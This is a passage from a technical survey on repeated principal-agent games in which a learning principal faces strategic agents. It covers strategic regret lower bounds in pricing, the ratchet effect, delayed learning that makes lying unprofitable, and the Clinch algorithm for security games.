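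Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, extend the result to a broad range of mean-based learners and to optimisers that may randomise. In the games they construct, the optimiser must spend rounds preparing an option before it can gain from it, and preparing incompatible options limits its reward. Finding the best plan therefore means finding a large set of compatible options, which is a well-known hard problem.

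The optimiser has an easier problem in zero-sum games, but less to gain. By best-responding to the learner's current probabilities in each round, it earns at least the value of the game, and the learner's regret limits how much more it could earn with any other plan.

These results give a learner little protection, because they concern the best plans in the hardest games, and an optimiser needs only a profitable plan. In both the game with Left, Mid and Right and the three-effort contract, a plan with a single change halfway through was profitable.

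### When the principal is the learner

In the two-bonus example, the employer is the learner and the worker is the optimiser. The worker sees the bonus before responding, so a strategy is a plan for responding to each bonus.

| Worker's plan | Employer's profit at 0.3 | Employer's profit at 0.7 | Employer's best reply | Worker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make an effort for either bonus | 0.7 | 0.3 | Offer 0.3 | 0.1 |
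| Make an effort only for 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | Offer 0.7 | 0.5 |

A worker who sticks to "I work only for 0.7" becomes the leader. The employer still names the bonus first in each round, but over the whole game it adapts to the worker's plan. The result about Stackelberg values now benefits the worker. Like the deceptive buyer facing a no-regret seller, a patient worker can secure about 0.5 per round from *any* employer with low hindsight regret.

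Low swap regret limits the worker to its Stackelberg value as leader, plus a term that vanishes over time. That value is 0.5 per round, the most the worker could ever get from this employer, so the limit permits the worker's whole gain from deception. With only two bonuses to choose from, the employer already has low swap regret under EXP3, so it gains nothing by switching to an algorithm designed for low swap regret. The explore-then-commit employer that the worker deceived by refusing 58 times had swap regret of only 0.6.

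Adding more bonus levels would not help. As long as the highest bonus leaves the employer some profit, the worker can refuse to work for any lower one, and the employer's best reply is to pay the highest.

The term "manipulable" can be misleading here. Hartline calls an algorithm manipulable if the other player can earn more than its own Stackelberg value in the long run. By that definition, a low-swap-regret employer is not manipulable, even though the worker can still profit from refusing work that would have paid. Using a non-manipulable algorithm helps a learning agent whose principal would be the leader anyway, because it rules out free-fall contracts and similar tricks. But a learning principal wants to keep the leader's role, and low swap regret doesn't help with that.

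### Who leads depends on who adjusts faster

*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) studies how a principal can gain or lose the leader's role. The principal uses a statistical model to make decisions about people who can alter the model's input data. In one example, if a company leaves its spam filter unchanged for months, spammers write whatever gets past it, and the company leads. If the company retrains the filter every few hours and the spammers change their emails only once a week, the spammers do better to anticipate how the filter will react to each new kind of email, so they lead.

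Zrnic and colleagues prove that ordinary learning can produce either order of play. Play approaches the outcome in which the principal leads if the principal updates much more slowly than the agents, and the outcome in which the agents lead if it updates much faster. The proofs assume that both sides learn reasonably well and that their payoffs change smoothly with their choices.

Following is not always worse than leading. Suppose a lender uses a score to predict how well applicants will do, and applicants can inflate their scores by up to 2 points. If no one could inflate their score, the lender would give each point a weight of 1. A lender who leads expects applicants to inflate their scores as much as possible, so it gives each point a weight of only 0.2. The applicants inflate their scores by 2, which raises their predictions by 0.4.

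If the applicants lead as a group, they inflate their scores by only 1 point, because the lender would respond to more inflation by trusting the score less. The lender gives each point a weight of 0.5, and the predictions rise by 0.5. Excluding unavoidable noise, the lender's average loss from errors falls from 0.4 to 0.25, so both sides benefit.

The two-bonus employer has no such consolation, because it only loses when the worker leads.

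The employer also loses the lead even though it adjusts slowly, changing the bonus at most twice in 1,000 rounds. The agents in the model of Zrnic and colleagues adapt to the current rule while it lasts. A worker who values all rounds equally instead plans for the whole game and can wait for the employer to react, but a worker with a discount factor of 0.98 would not find the wait worthwhile. To keep the lead against a worker who plans ahead, the employer therefore has to adjust slowly relative to the worker's effective horizon, no matter how often the worker changes its behaviour.

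## What patience and commitment rule out

The more patient the worker, the more slowly an employer has to adjust to keep the lead. Amin and colleagues prove that, whatever algorithm a seller uses, some buyer causes strategic regret (the shortfall from what an honest buyer would have paid) of at least Tγ/12 when prices and values lie between 0 and 1. Here Tγ is the buyer's effective horizon. Against a buyer who does not discount, the regret therefore grows in proportion to T.

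### Why every seller loses to some buyer

The proof reduces the repeated game to a single sale and shows that no single sale does well with every buyer. Whatever algorithm the seller uses, a buyer with a fixed value w for the good has a most profitable plan of responses. A buyer with a different value v could follow the same plan, and the seller could not tell the two apart. Choosing a plan is therefore like reporting a value, and the most profitable report is the true one.

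In a hypothetical one-time sale, the buyer reports a value w and the seller simulates the whole repeated game between the algorithm and the plan for w. The seller then picks one simulated round at random, choosing round t with probability γ^(t−1)/Tγ, and carries out its outcome at that round's price. With γ = 0.5 and three rounds, the probabilities are 57%, 29% and 14%.

With these probabilities, the buyer's expected surplus in the one-time sale (the value it receives minus the price it pays) is its discounted surplus in the repeated game divided by Tγ. The report that is best in the repeated game is therefore best in the one-time sale, so the sale is incentive compatible. The buyer also can't expect to lose by taking part, because it could have refused every price in the repeated game.

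An incentive-compatible sale cannot collect every buyer's full value. Let R be the seller's expected revenue from a buyer whose value is 1/4. This buyer pays at most 1/4 per sale on average, so the seller must sell to it with probability at least 4R. A buyer whose value is 1/2 could report 1/4, receive goods worth at least 1/2 × 4R = 2R on average, pay R, and keep at least R. Reporting truthfully must leave this buyer at least as well off, so the seller's revenue from it is at least R below 1/2. Revenue from the buyer whose value is 1/4 is 1/4 − R below that value. The two shortfalls add up to at least 1/4, so one of them is at least 1/8.

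Multiplying the one-time shortfall by Tγ gives the seller's regret in the repeated game with each round discounted at the buyer's rate. The seller does not discount, but if the buyer never pays more than its value, no round has negative regret, so removing the discount cannot lower the total.

However, a buyer sometimes has reason to overpay. For example, a seller could ask for a price of 1 and promise to give the good away in all later rounds if the buyer accepts. Amin and colleagues show that the bound still holds. A buyer overpays only for later gains, since it would otherwise stop buying. Those gains have more weight without discounting, so the buyer's total surplus is at least as large as it is with discounting. The seller's strategic regret is therefore at least Tγ times the shortfall in the one-time sale.

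### How large the unavoidable loss is

Amin and colleagues state in a lemma that the one-time shortfall is at least 1/10 for some buyer, but their proof establishes only 1/12, the figure in their theorem. The proof uses the same two values but splits the loss between them unevenly. The even split above gives 1/8, so the lemma is correct and the regret is at least Tγ/8.

A different choice of buyers gives a larger constant. Suppose the buyer's value is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A seller who posts a price p sells with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average. The best price is 1/2, which earns 1/4, and a theorem by Roger Myerson implies that no other one-time scheme earns more. Since the average value is 1/2, the average shortfall is at least 1/4, and the shortfall must be at least that large for some buyer. Over 1,000 rounds, the regret is at least 25 for some buyer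 with γ = 0.99 and at least 250 for some buyer who values all rounds equally.

Zuo (2026), in *The Power of Menus in Dynamic Pricing*, derives a bound from just two possible values, a low one L and a high one H. For one of them, the regret is at least

Tγ × L(H − L)/H.

This formula gives Tγ/8 for values of 1/4 and 1/2, and Tγ/4 for values of 1/2 and 1.

To apply the bound to the two-bonus example, suppose the employer may offer any bonus and effort costs the worker either 0.2 or 0.6. The two possible workers correspond to buyers with values of 0.8 and 0.4, so the employer's regret with one of them is at least 0.2Tγ. Over 1,000 rounds, this minimum is about 20 if γ is 0.99 and 200 if the worker does not discount future payoffs.

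If the high-cost worker works in a fraction a of the rounds, the employer misses out on 0.4 in each of the others, so it loses at least 0.4(1 − a) per round. The low-cost worker could imitate this behaviour and be paid enough to cover a cost of 0.6 while bearing a cost of only 0.2, so the employer must leave it at least 0.4a per round. Hiring the high-cost worker less often therefore reduces the loss to the low-cost worker but wastes more projects. The bound comes from the best compromise, a = 1/2, which gives a loss of 0.2 per round with either worker.

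If the workers are fully patient, an employer can achieve this compromise without learning anything.

| Employer's rule for 1,000 rounds | Profit if effort costs 0.2 | Profit if effort costs 0.6 | Regret if effort costs 0.2 | Regret if effort costs 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always offer 0.2 | 800 | 0 | 0 | 400 |
| Always offer 0.6 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| Toss a coin each round between 0.2 and 0.6 | 600 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

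The employer who tosses a coin learns the worker's cost the first time it offers 0.2, because only the low-cost worker accepts. The worker has no reason to hide this, since its responses don't affect later bonuses. But the employer has to keep tossing the coin, and no algorithm that used the information could have a smaller worst-case regret. Amin and colleagues make the same point about a seller who draws every price at random. The seller quickly learns how much a patient buyer is willing to pay, but the buyer would respond differently if the seller were going to use what it learned.

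The proof makes this conclusion exact when the buyer does not discount. Every round then has the same probability in the one-time sale, so the sale earns as much from each type of buyer as the algorithm earns per round. The seller would be no worse off repeating that sale in every round instead of running the algorithm. Therefore, although the seller can learn a fully patient buyer's type, the seller cannot profit from it.

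### The same result in economics

Treating a plan as a report applies the revelation principle, a basic tool of mechanism design. The principal can replace any scheme with a direct mechanism, which asks for the agent's type, and get the same outcome the scheme produces when the agent responds optimally. Honesty is the agent's best answer because the principal promises an honest agent everything that lying would have achieved.

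In the original two-bonus example, the explore-then-commit employer could ask the worker what effort costs. If the worker answered 0.2, the employer would have to excuse it from working in rounds 43 to 100 and pay it 0.7 from round 101 on. The worker could then safely tell the truth, but the employer would still earn only 299.4.

If both sides discount the future equally and the agent's type never changes, the principal can do no better than repeat the best one-time scheme. Zuo reports that Tilman Börgers's textbook calls this "false dynamics", while *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* calls the pricing version the No Learning Theorem. For example, suppose a buyer's value is equally likely to be 8, 35 or 96. The best one-time price is 96, which earns 32 on average. If the seller meets the same buyer repeatedly, no policy of lowering the price after a refusal earns more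 than 32 per round.

*The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1985) gives a short proof that, in its two-period model, a principal who can make binding promises should promise to ignore what it learns in the first period. Both sides give the second period a weight of δ. If a scheme sets different terms in each period, the principal can instead hold the same lottery in both periods, giving the agent the first period's terms with probability 1/(1 + δ) and the second period's terms with probability δ/(1 + δ). Both players expect the same total as before, and the agent still has no reason to lie. But the lottery is a one-time scheme, so repeating it cannot be better than repeating the best one-time scheme.

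The proof requires the agent's type to stay the same. Laffont and Tirole describe earlier work by Baron and Besanko and by Roberts on agents whose type changes independently from one period to the next. When such an agent signs the contract, it knows no more than the principal about the later periods. The best contract is then fully efficient from the second period on, and all the losses occur in the first.

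Equal discounting matters too, because the odds in the lottery have to suit both players. If the agent is less patient, the two can gain from trading across time even when the principal learns nothing. Zuo describes an extreme case that Börgers points out, in which the seller lends the buyer money. A buyer with γ = 0.99 would accept $1 in round 1 and promise to repay almost $22,900 in round 1,000. Zuo excludes such loans by letting the buyer leave at any time, since the buyer would leave before repaying.

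### Asking and watching are equally good

In a direct mechanism, the agent reports its type, while a learning algorithm infers the type from the agent's choices. Zuo proves that neither method has an advantage when a seller faces a single buyer with a fixed value. The algorithms in this result may offer a menu in each round that sets a price for each probability of receiving the good. An ordinary posted price is a menu with two entries, buying and not buying.

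The revelation principle converts any such algorithm into a direct mechanism. The reverse is harder because a direct mechanism can charge two buyers different prices for the same thing if they reported different values, whereas buyers choosing from a menu would both take the cheaper entry. Zuo solves this by charging both buyers the lower price and postponing the rest of the higher one.

Suppose γ is 0.9, and the direct mechanism charges one buyer 0.50 and another 0.32 for the same probability of receiving the good. The menu charges both 0.32, and the first buyer pays an extra 0.18/0.9 = 0.20 in the next round. This makes no difference to the first buyer, and the seller, who does not discount, gains 0.02. The first buyer stays to pay because an incentive-compatible mechanism has to give it enough surplus in later rounds. If the next round still doesn't distinguish the two buyers, the seller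 postpones the difference again. By the last round, any buyers who have made identical choices must owe the same amount, or one of them would have had a reason to lie.

The seller therefore gains nothing by asking questions, and the lower bound of order Tγ applies to menus as well as to single prices. Zuo constructs a menu algorithm with regret of that order, so only the constant in the bound could be improved.

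### Games in which learning pays

Pricing is an unusually difficult case. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* gives examples in which a leader benefits from learning about an equally patient follower. In one, the buyer again has a value of 8, 35 or 96, but the seller can charge only 22, 40 or 61. The seller may also announce a lottery over these prices, which the buyer must accept or refuse before the draw.

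The best static policy is a lottery between 22 and 61 with an average price of 35, which earns 23⅓ per round. With two rounds, the seller can do better by asking for 61 first. If the buyer accepts, the price stays at 61, and if not, it falls to an average of 35. A buyer with a value of 96 accepts, because buying twice at 61 gains it 70 in total, while refusing first and then paying an average of 35 gains it only 61. The buyer with a value of 35 buys only in the second round, and the seller earns 26⅙ per round on average. This is still less than the 32 the seller could earn if it could charge 96, so learning recovers only part of what it loses from the restricted prices.

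In another example, which combines learning with a reward, the follower is one of two equally likely types. In the first round, the leader chooses an action that earns it 7 if the second type cooperates, though that type would gain 1 more in that round by refusing. The leader makes up for this by promising better terms in the second round to a follower who cooperates. The leader earns 5⅜ per round, compared with 5⅙ from the best static strategy. A static strategy would earn less than 5⅜ even if the leader knew the follower's type, so part of the gain comes from the promise.

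The paper also gives a general condition under which learning helps. Under the best static strategy, some group of follower types must respond differently from all the others, and the leader must prefer a different strategy for that group. The leader then plays the static strategy until the last round and changes it only if the follower has responded like a member of the group throughout. If the game is long enough, other types won't imitate the group, because they would have to choose an inferior response in every earlier round for a single reward.

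Pricing does not meet this condition, because a buyer whose value equals the best price is indifferent between buying and refusing. This buyer therefore loses nothing by imitating someone who refuses.

In randomly generated games, the probability that learning helps approaches one as the number of follower types grows. However, this result doesn't establish how much learning helps. Under the policy in the proof, the leader doesn't use what it has learned until the last round, so the policy's advantage per round shrinks as the game gets longer. Finding the best policy is computationally hard in general, but a simpler policy that learns only in the first few rounds performed well in simulations.

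These results also depend on the leader's aim, which is to maximize its average payoff over the possible types, given known probabilities. The paper contrasts them with earlier work by Balseiro and colleagues, who find that a static scheme maximizes the leader's worst-case payoff under two assumptions that these games satisfy.

### When the principal cannot keep a promise

So far, the principal has been able to commit to its algorithm. Without commitment, the agent expects the principal to use whatever it learns. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, describes basing future targets partly on current performance as almost universal in economic planning. As a result, firms hold back output to avoid higher targets, which is known as the ratchet effect.

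Suppose an employer and a worker interact for two rounds and weigh both equally. A successful project is worth 1 to the employer. Effort costs 0.2 for three quarters of workers and 0.6 for the rest. An employer who can commit does best by promising a bonus of 0.2 in both rounds. The low-cost workers accept, and the employer earns 0.75 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.2 on average.

Now suppose the employer cannot promise anything about the second round. If every low-cost worker accepted 0.2 in the first round, the employer would infer from a refusal that effort cost 0.6 and would raise the bonus to 0.6. A low-cost worker could therefore gain 0.4 by refusing. To offset that gain, the employer would have to pay 0.6 in the first round, but the high-cost worker would accept that too, so the employer would learn nothing. The most the employer can earn over the two rounds is 1.0, for example by paying everyone 0.6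 in the first round, which earns 0.4, and offering 0.2 in the second, which earns 0.6 on average.

*Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) works out when a firm reveals its productivity to a central planner. The firm has either high or low productivity, and the planner pays it a bonus for each unit it produces. A highly productive firm can hide its productivity by producing only as much as a less productive one would. It loses some of its bonus in the first period but gets better terms from the planner in the second. It always hides its productivity if the loss is small compared with the later gain, and always reveals it if the loss is large. In between, it chooses at random whether to hide, so the planner learns something but not everything.

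The planner can make hiding more expensive by raising the first-period bonus. Freixas and colleagues work out an example in which the firm's cost rises with the square of its output and falls in proportion to its productivity. Let s be the bonus the planner would offer if it knew the firm's productivity, and let H and L be the high and low productivities. Every productive firm reveals itself only if the first-period bonus is at least

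s × √(δH/(H − L)).

With δ = 0.9, this is 1.34 times s if one type is twice as productive as the other, and more than three times s if one is only 10% more productive. Similar firms are therefore the most expensive to tell apart, even though the planner gains little from doing so.

Laffont and Tirole prove that if productivity can take any value in a range, no first-period scheme separates all the types. A firm that reveals its type exactly makes no profit in the second period. If it pretends to be slightly less efficient, it gains more in the second period than it loses in the first, because the loss from a small lie depends on the square of its size, as in the game with the hidden target.

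The regulator could try to prevent this by paying firms extra in the first period for revealing that they are efficient. But any payment large enough to persuade an efficient firm to do so would also tempt a slightly less efficient firm to imitate it, take the extra pay, and quit before the second period, when the terms would be too demanding for it.

A signed contract may not solve the problem either, since both sides might later agree to change it. In the two-round example, suppose the employer has contracted to pay 0.2 in both rounds, and the worker refuses to work in the first. If the employer concludes that effort costs 0.6, both sides can gain by raising the second bonus to slightly above 0.6. A low-cost worker who expected this would also refuse to work in the first round. Hart and Tirole's *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics* (1988) studies this case and finds that the best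 long-term contract closely resembles what happens when a seller of durable goods cannot commit to future prices. Buyers have a similar reason to wait, since they expect the seller to lower the price for those who have not yet bought.

### Two reasons to hide information

The ratchet effect resembles the manipulation of a known algorithm, since in both cases the agent hides information to get better terms later. But in the ratchet effect, the agent doesn't need to know any algorithm, only to foresee that the principal will use the information for its own benefit. The principal would like to promise not to, but the agent wouldn't believe it.

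The explore-then-commit employer makes a binding promise and keeps it, but it promises to react to the worker's responses in a way that the worker can exploit. It could have promised something else, such as a fixed bonus. More commitment would help in the two-round example, but the explore-then-commit employer needs a better algorithm. Even the best algorithm is subject to the lower bound of order Tγ, which Amin and colleagues prove for a seller with full power to commit.

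The ability to commit never hurts the principal, since it could always commit to whatever it would have done anyway. But publishing an algorithm is a commitment only if the principal can't change it later. Laffont and Tirole give several reasons why principals often lack this power. A government cannot bind its successors, contracts are costly to write, and no one can foresee every contingency. They also quote Katz and Kahn's observation that workers traditionally doubt that management will maintain a high piece rate for those who earn much more than the standard.

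### Is the agent really less patient?

Since a seller doesn't benefit from learning from a fully patient buyer, most positive results assume that the agent discounts the future more than the principal does. Besides the film example, Amin and colleagues point to advertisers who want to reach people who have recently looked at their products. The value of reaching them fades quickly, while the website selling the ads can wait for its revenue.

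These examples fit the model imperfectly. In the model, the buyer is willing to pay just as much for the good in later rounds but cares less about the surplus from those rounds. An advertiser whose film came out long ago would also be willing to pay less, which would reduce the seller's revenue even if the advertiser were honest.

The risk that the agent will leave justifies treating it as less patient than the principal only if the principal can still use what it has learned afterwards, for example because the next worker has similar costs. If not, the benefit of learning ends when the agent leaves, so the principal should discount the future for the same reason. The two sides are then equally patient, and the No Learning Theorem applies in pricing.

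Nedelec and colleagues call the difference in patience an "(artificial) asymmetry". The intermediaries that bid for advertisers have no obvious reason to be less patient than the sellers. Setting each bidder's minimum price from its competitors' bids can also discourage lying, but this fails when one bidder has much higher values than the rest. Nedelec and colleagues conclude that none of these methods ensures truthful bidding in online advertising, where bidders differ and need not be impatient.

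The principal is sometimes less patient than the agent. Laffont and Tirole point out that a government that may soon lose office is likely to care less about the future than the firm it regulates. Such a government has even less reason to pay for information that will mainly benefit its successor.

An agent that discounts heavily from week to week can still be very patient from round to round. Suppose a company bids a million times a day and gives profits a week away half the weight of profits today. Its discount factor per round is about 0.9999999, and its effective horizon in a long game is about 10 million rounds. If the seller has a week to learn and profit, the bound of Tγ/4 amounts to at least 18% of the highest possible value per round for some buyer. If the seller has a year, the bound falls to 0.7%. A seller's ability to profit from learning therefore depends less on the number of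 auctions than on how long the relationship lasts relative to the buyer's planning horizon.

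## Slowing the learner so that lying does not pay

When the relationship lasts much longer than the agent's planning horizon, the principal can make lying unprofitable by reacting late. A lie lowers the agent's payoff immediately, but the agent gains nothing from it until the terms change. With a discount factor of 0.99, a payoff 760 rounds away is worth less than a two-thousandth of the same payoff today, so few lies bring a later gain large enough to offset the immediate loss.

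Haghtalab and colleagues turn this idea into a general method. The principal slows its learning until the agent responds almost honestly, so it needs only an algorithm that can learn from almost honest responses.

### What a delay guarantees

A learning rule is D-delayed if the terms in each round depend only on responses that are at least D rounds old. Suppose all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and let

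ε = γ^D/(1 − γ).

Then an agent who maximises its discounted payoff never gives a response that costs it more than ε in the current round.

To see why, suppose the agent plans a lie in round t that costs more than ε. It could instead give its best response in round t and afterwards respond exactly as it would have done after the lie. From round t + 1 to round t + D − 1, the principal has not yet used the response from round t, so the terms are the same as before (or have the same odds, if the principal draws them at random). The agent's payoffs in those rounds are therefore also the same. From round t + D on, the terms may be worse, but the agent loses at most 1 per round. Discounted to round t, the loss is at most

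γ^D + γ^(D+1) + γ^(D+2) + … = γ^D/(1 − γ) = ε.

The agent gains more than ε in round t by being honest, so the lie was a mistake. (The published proof has the agent keep its original plan after the honest response. That plan might respond differently to the new history, so the proof needs the imitation step used here.)

The agent's responses are therefore always ε-approximate best responses. Since γ^D is at most exp(−D(1 − γ)), the principal can achieve any chosen ε with a delay of

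D = ⌈Tγ log(Tγ/ε)⌉,

where Tγ is 1/(1 − γ), log is the natural logarithm and the brackets mean rounding up. The delay grows roughly in proportion to the agent's horizon but only slowly with precision. Making ε ten times smaller adds about 2.3 × Tγ rounds.

In the two-bonus example with γ = 0.99, a delay of 761 rounds brings ε down to 0.05. The worker loses at least 0.1 with each refusal, so the worker never refuses. But such a long delay is almost useless in a game of 1,000 rounds, because an employer who tried each bonus for 100 rounds could not use all the results until round 961.

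In a game of 100,000 rounds, the employer's strategic regret with the same delay would be only 344, even if it paid the high bonus while it waited. Without the delay, the worker would refuse 58 times and the employer's regret would be about 40,000.

The formula is conservative because it covers the case where a single lie changes all the later terms, while this worker needs 58 refusals to change anything. In the 1,000-round game, a pause of 62 rounds between the trials and the decision would be enough. The worker would still lose 2.90 by refusing, but the higher bonus would come so late that it would be worth only 2.87. However, the employer can't calculate the length of this pause without knowing the worker's cost of effort, which it is trying to learn.

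### Learning from almost honest responses

The principal still needs an algorithm that tolerates small errors. Corruption budgets don't fit this problem well because they limit the total amount of lying, and here the agent may lie slightly in every round. Haghtalab and colleagues treat these errors as adversarial and distinguish two kinds.

With pointwise errors, the principal's payoff is always close to what it would get from an honest agent. For example, a buyer who gives up at most ε per round acts as if the price were within ε of the real one. If demand changes smoothly with the price, the seller's expected revenue hardly changes.

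With bounded-region errors, the agent responds honestly to most terms but can do anything near the border where its best response changes. Consider the employer from the first section, whose worker is willing to make an effort once the bonus reaches 4. At a bonus of b, this worker gains 0.5b − 2 from making an effort. If the worker may sacrifice up to 0.05 per round, its response is unpredictable for any bonus between 3.9 and 4.1. At 4.1, the employer earns about 4.1 if the worker makes an effort and 1.2 if not. The employer can avoid this large error by offering slightly more than 4.1, which costs about 0.07 more than the best bonus.

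### Running an algorithm under delay

The simplest way to delay an algorithm is to run D separate copies of it in turn, an idea that Haghtalab and colleagues trace to Weinberger and Ordentlich. Each copy acts once every D rounds and receives only the responses to its own offers, so a response cannot affect any offer until D rounds later.

This is wasteful because each copy has to learn everything separately. If the original algorithm has regret R(T), the D copies together can have regret of up to D × R(T/D). For an algorithm with regret of order √T, a delay of 761 multiplies regret by about 28. If regret is logarithmic, the factor is close to 761 in a very long game.

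Batching is often a more efficient way to delay feedback. The principal sets the terms for a whole batch of rounds in advance and looks at the responses only when the batch is over. Responses near the end of a batch would still affect the terms soon afterward, so the principal can run two copies of the algorithm on alternate batches. This makes the delay at least as long as a batch and at most doubles the regret.

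Within a batch, the principal can vary the terms to learn more. Suppose it is trying out K options and dropping those that prove inferior. Because of the delay, it continues to play a bad option for a while after collecting enough evidence against it. If m options remain, the bad one gets only about D/m of the extra rounds. Over the whole game, the extra plays add up to about

D × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K),

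or roughly D log K. With ten options and a delay of 761, that is about 2,230 rounds. The delay adds this amount to the regret and does not multiply it.

A principal searching for the best terms can use one round of each batch to test new terms and the rest to offer the best terms found so far. The loss from waiting then shrinks as the search progresses. If the loss per round halves after each batch, the total loss from waiting is at most about twice the loss in the first batch.

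### Guarding targets

The paper's main application is security games. A defender divides its guards among n targets, and an attacker sees the probability that each target is guarded before choosing one. More protection makes a target less attractive to the attacker and reduces the harm to the defender if it is attacked. The defender doesn't know how much the attacker values each target.

Suppose a defender has one guard for three targets, worth 1, 0.8 and 0.2 to an attacker, who gets a target's value only if the guard is elsewhere. The defender does best to guard the first target with probability 5/9, the second with probability 4/9 and the third never. The attacker then expects 0.44 from either of the first two and 0.2 from the third, so guarding the third would be a waste.

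Haghtalab and colleagues call a strategy conservative if it protects only targets that the attacker is willing to attack. They prove that exactly one conservative strategy is best for the defender, and that this strategy also gives the attacker the lowest payoff of any conservative strategy. Earlier algorithms solved a separate problem for each target the attacker might choose. Because of this result, the defender can instead run a single search for the conservative strategy that minimizes the attacker's payoff.

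Every attack narrows that search. If the attacker chooses a target guarded with probability x, the best strategy must guard that target with probability at least x. With less protection, the attacker could earn more there than it earns now, but the best strategy holds the attacker to the lowest possible payoff.

The Clinch algorithm is based on this observation. In its simplest version, for a single guard, the defender keeps a minimum probability for each target, starting at zero. In each query, the defender sets every target's probability to its minimum plus an equal share of the unassigned probability, then waits for the attack. The attacked target's probability becomes its new minimum. The first four queries in the example go as follows.

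| Query | Protection of the three targets | Attacker's expected payoffs | Attacked target | Probability still unassigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.67, 0.53, 0.13 | First | 67% |
| 2 | 56%, 22%, 22% | 0.44, 0.62, 0.16 | Second | 44% |
| 3 | 48%, 37%, 15% | 0.52, 0.50, 0.17 | First | 30% |
| 4 | 58%, 32%, 10% | 0.42, 0.54, 0.18 | Second | 20% |

Each query assigns a third of the remaining probability. After 12 queries, less than 1% is left, so every minimum is within one percentage point of the best strategy. With n targets, each query assigns 1/n of the remainder, and the number of queries needed grows roughly in proportion to n.

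The general version handles more complicated limits on the guards. The defender plays the centre of gravity of the strategies still possible, and each attack rules out a constant fraction of them. To allow for small lies, the defender sets each new minimum slightly below the probability it just used. Finally, it removes any wasted protection and guards its preferred target slightly less, so that the attacker strictly prefers to attack that target.

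Clinch finds an approximately optimal strategy with Õ(n) queries, where the tilde means that logarithmic factors are omitted. To find an exact optimum in the earlier setting, it needs on the order of n² queries for each bit of precision in the payoffs, compared with n³ for the best earlier algorithm. The approximate version is close to the best possible, because each attack reveals only one of n targets, while describing the best strategy takes information proportional to n.

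To deal with a non-myopic attacker, the defender runs Clinch in stages, halving the permitted error each time. After each query, it plays the best strategy found so far for about Tγ rounds, multiplied by a logarithmic factor. There are about log T stages of roughly n queries, so the queries cost about n log T in total. The waiting costs about nTγ in the first stage and half as much in each later one. The regret is therefore

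Õ(n(log T + Tγ)).

A sentence in the paper's introduction omits the n in front of Tγ, but the theorem includes it. If the defender repeated every query until the delay was over, the regret would be of order nTγ log² T.

The proof assumes that the attacker's payoffs change neither too quickly nor too slowly with protection. It also assumes that any target the defender can get the attacker to choose remains a best response over some minimum range of protection. The constants in these assumptions affect the regret only through logarithms.

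### Other games

The cost of the delay varies widely across the four applications in the paper.

| Problem | Kind of error | Regret, up to logarithmic factors |
|---|---|---|
| Security game with n targets | Bounded-region | n(log T + Tγ) |
| Pricing for a buyer whose value varies at random | Pointwise | √T + Tγ |
| Classifying people by d features that they can alter | Pointwise | Tγ^(1/4) × √d × T^(3/4) |
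| Any finite game in which the principal has m + 1 actions | Bounded-region | Tγ × (√m/V + m³) |

In the classification problem, the agent might be a tutoring school that prepares many students for the same exam. The principal runs D separate copies of an algorithm whose regret is of order T^(3/4), and each copy handles T/D rounds. Total regret is then of order D × (T/D)^(3/4) = D^(1/4) × T^(3/4), so even a long delay D increases regret only modestly. For an effective horizon of 100 rounds, the delay multiplies regret by about 3.2, ignoring logarithms.

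The result for finite games is much weaker. The principal starts by choosing strategies at random until one falls well inside the region where the agent gives the response the principal wants. V is the volume of a ball with half the radius of one that fits inside this region. The paper's summary table omits V, but it can dominate the bound. With six actions and a radius of 0.05 for the smaller ball, 1/V is about 600,000.

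### When the principal does not know the agent's patience

The delay needed to deter lying depends on γ, which the principal may not know. A very long delay is safe but slows learning, while one that is too short leaves the agent with a reason to lie. For security games, Haghtalab and colleagues solve this problem by adapting the method Lykouris and colleagues use when the amount of corruption is unknown.

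The defender runs about log T copies of Clinch. The first acts in every second round, the next in every fourth, then every eighth, and so on, so each copy has twice the delay of the one before. Each copy keeps a range of candidate strategies. The attacker may fool the fast copies, but the ranges of all copies with a long enough delay contain the best strategy.

To choose a strategy, the defender starts with the slowest copy's range and intersects it with the ranges of faster and faster copies, stopping before the intersection becomes empty. The result always lies inside the range of the fastest reliable copy. A fooled copy can therefore do little harm, and the defender doesn't need to know which copies the attacker has fooled.

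The copies should also wait before sharing a new range. Otherwise, the agent could lie to a slow copy and benefit immediately through a fast one. In the published pseudocode, the copies share ranges immediately, but adding a wait seems straightforward.

This method has regret of order n log T × (log T + Tγ), ignoring smaller logarithmic factors. The agent's horizon, Tγ, is now multiplied by log T because the slow copies act so rarely that their searches take a long time. In pricing with random values, the same approach gives √T + Tγ up to logarithmic factors, the same bound as when the seller knows γ.

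### Private types and hidden actions

In the games so far, the principal sees the agent's response and knows its own payoff function. Wu, Zhong and Yang (2025), in *Learning to Lead*, drop both assumptions. In each round, the agent draws a private type, such as a new cost or taste. The principal announces a menu with one lottery over its own actions for each type, and the agent reports a type, perhaps falsely. The principal draws an action from the lottery for the reported type, and the agent then takes an action the principal can't see.

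The principal observes only the report, the outcome and its own reward. It doesn't know either player's reward function, how common each type is, the discount factor or the length of the game. The agent knows all of these, as well as the principal's algorithm.

The principal begins by learning the agent's preferences from its choices among lotteries. If the principal has three actions, a single angle can describe each type's preferences as a direction in a plane, because only the differences between the agent's payoffs matter, not their overall scale. The principal offers two lotteries that shift the odds in opposite directions, and each type chooses the one closer to its own direction.

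After enough rounds for every type to appear, the reports show which halves of the circle contain at least one type. The principal then divides those halves again. Twenty divisions locate an angle to within 0.0004 degrees. With more actions, the principal estimates several angles for each type and has to work out which angles belong to the same type. It never learns, and does not need to learn, which true type goes with which label.

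In the second stage, the principal looks for the menu that brings it the highest reward. A small error in the estimated preferences could make one type choose the lottery meant for another, which might greatly reduce the principal's reward. The principal therefore considers only menus under which every type would strictly prefer its own lottery, for all preferences still consistent with the data. Among these menus, it chooses the one with the highest optimistic estimate of its own reward, as UCB does.

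Both stages include delays. In the second stage, the principal updates the menu in one round and then offers the same menu for the rest of the block. Wu and colleagues prove that the expected strategic regret is at most of order √T × (log T)³.

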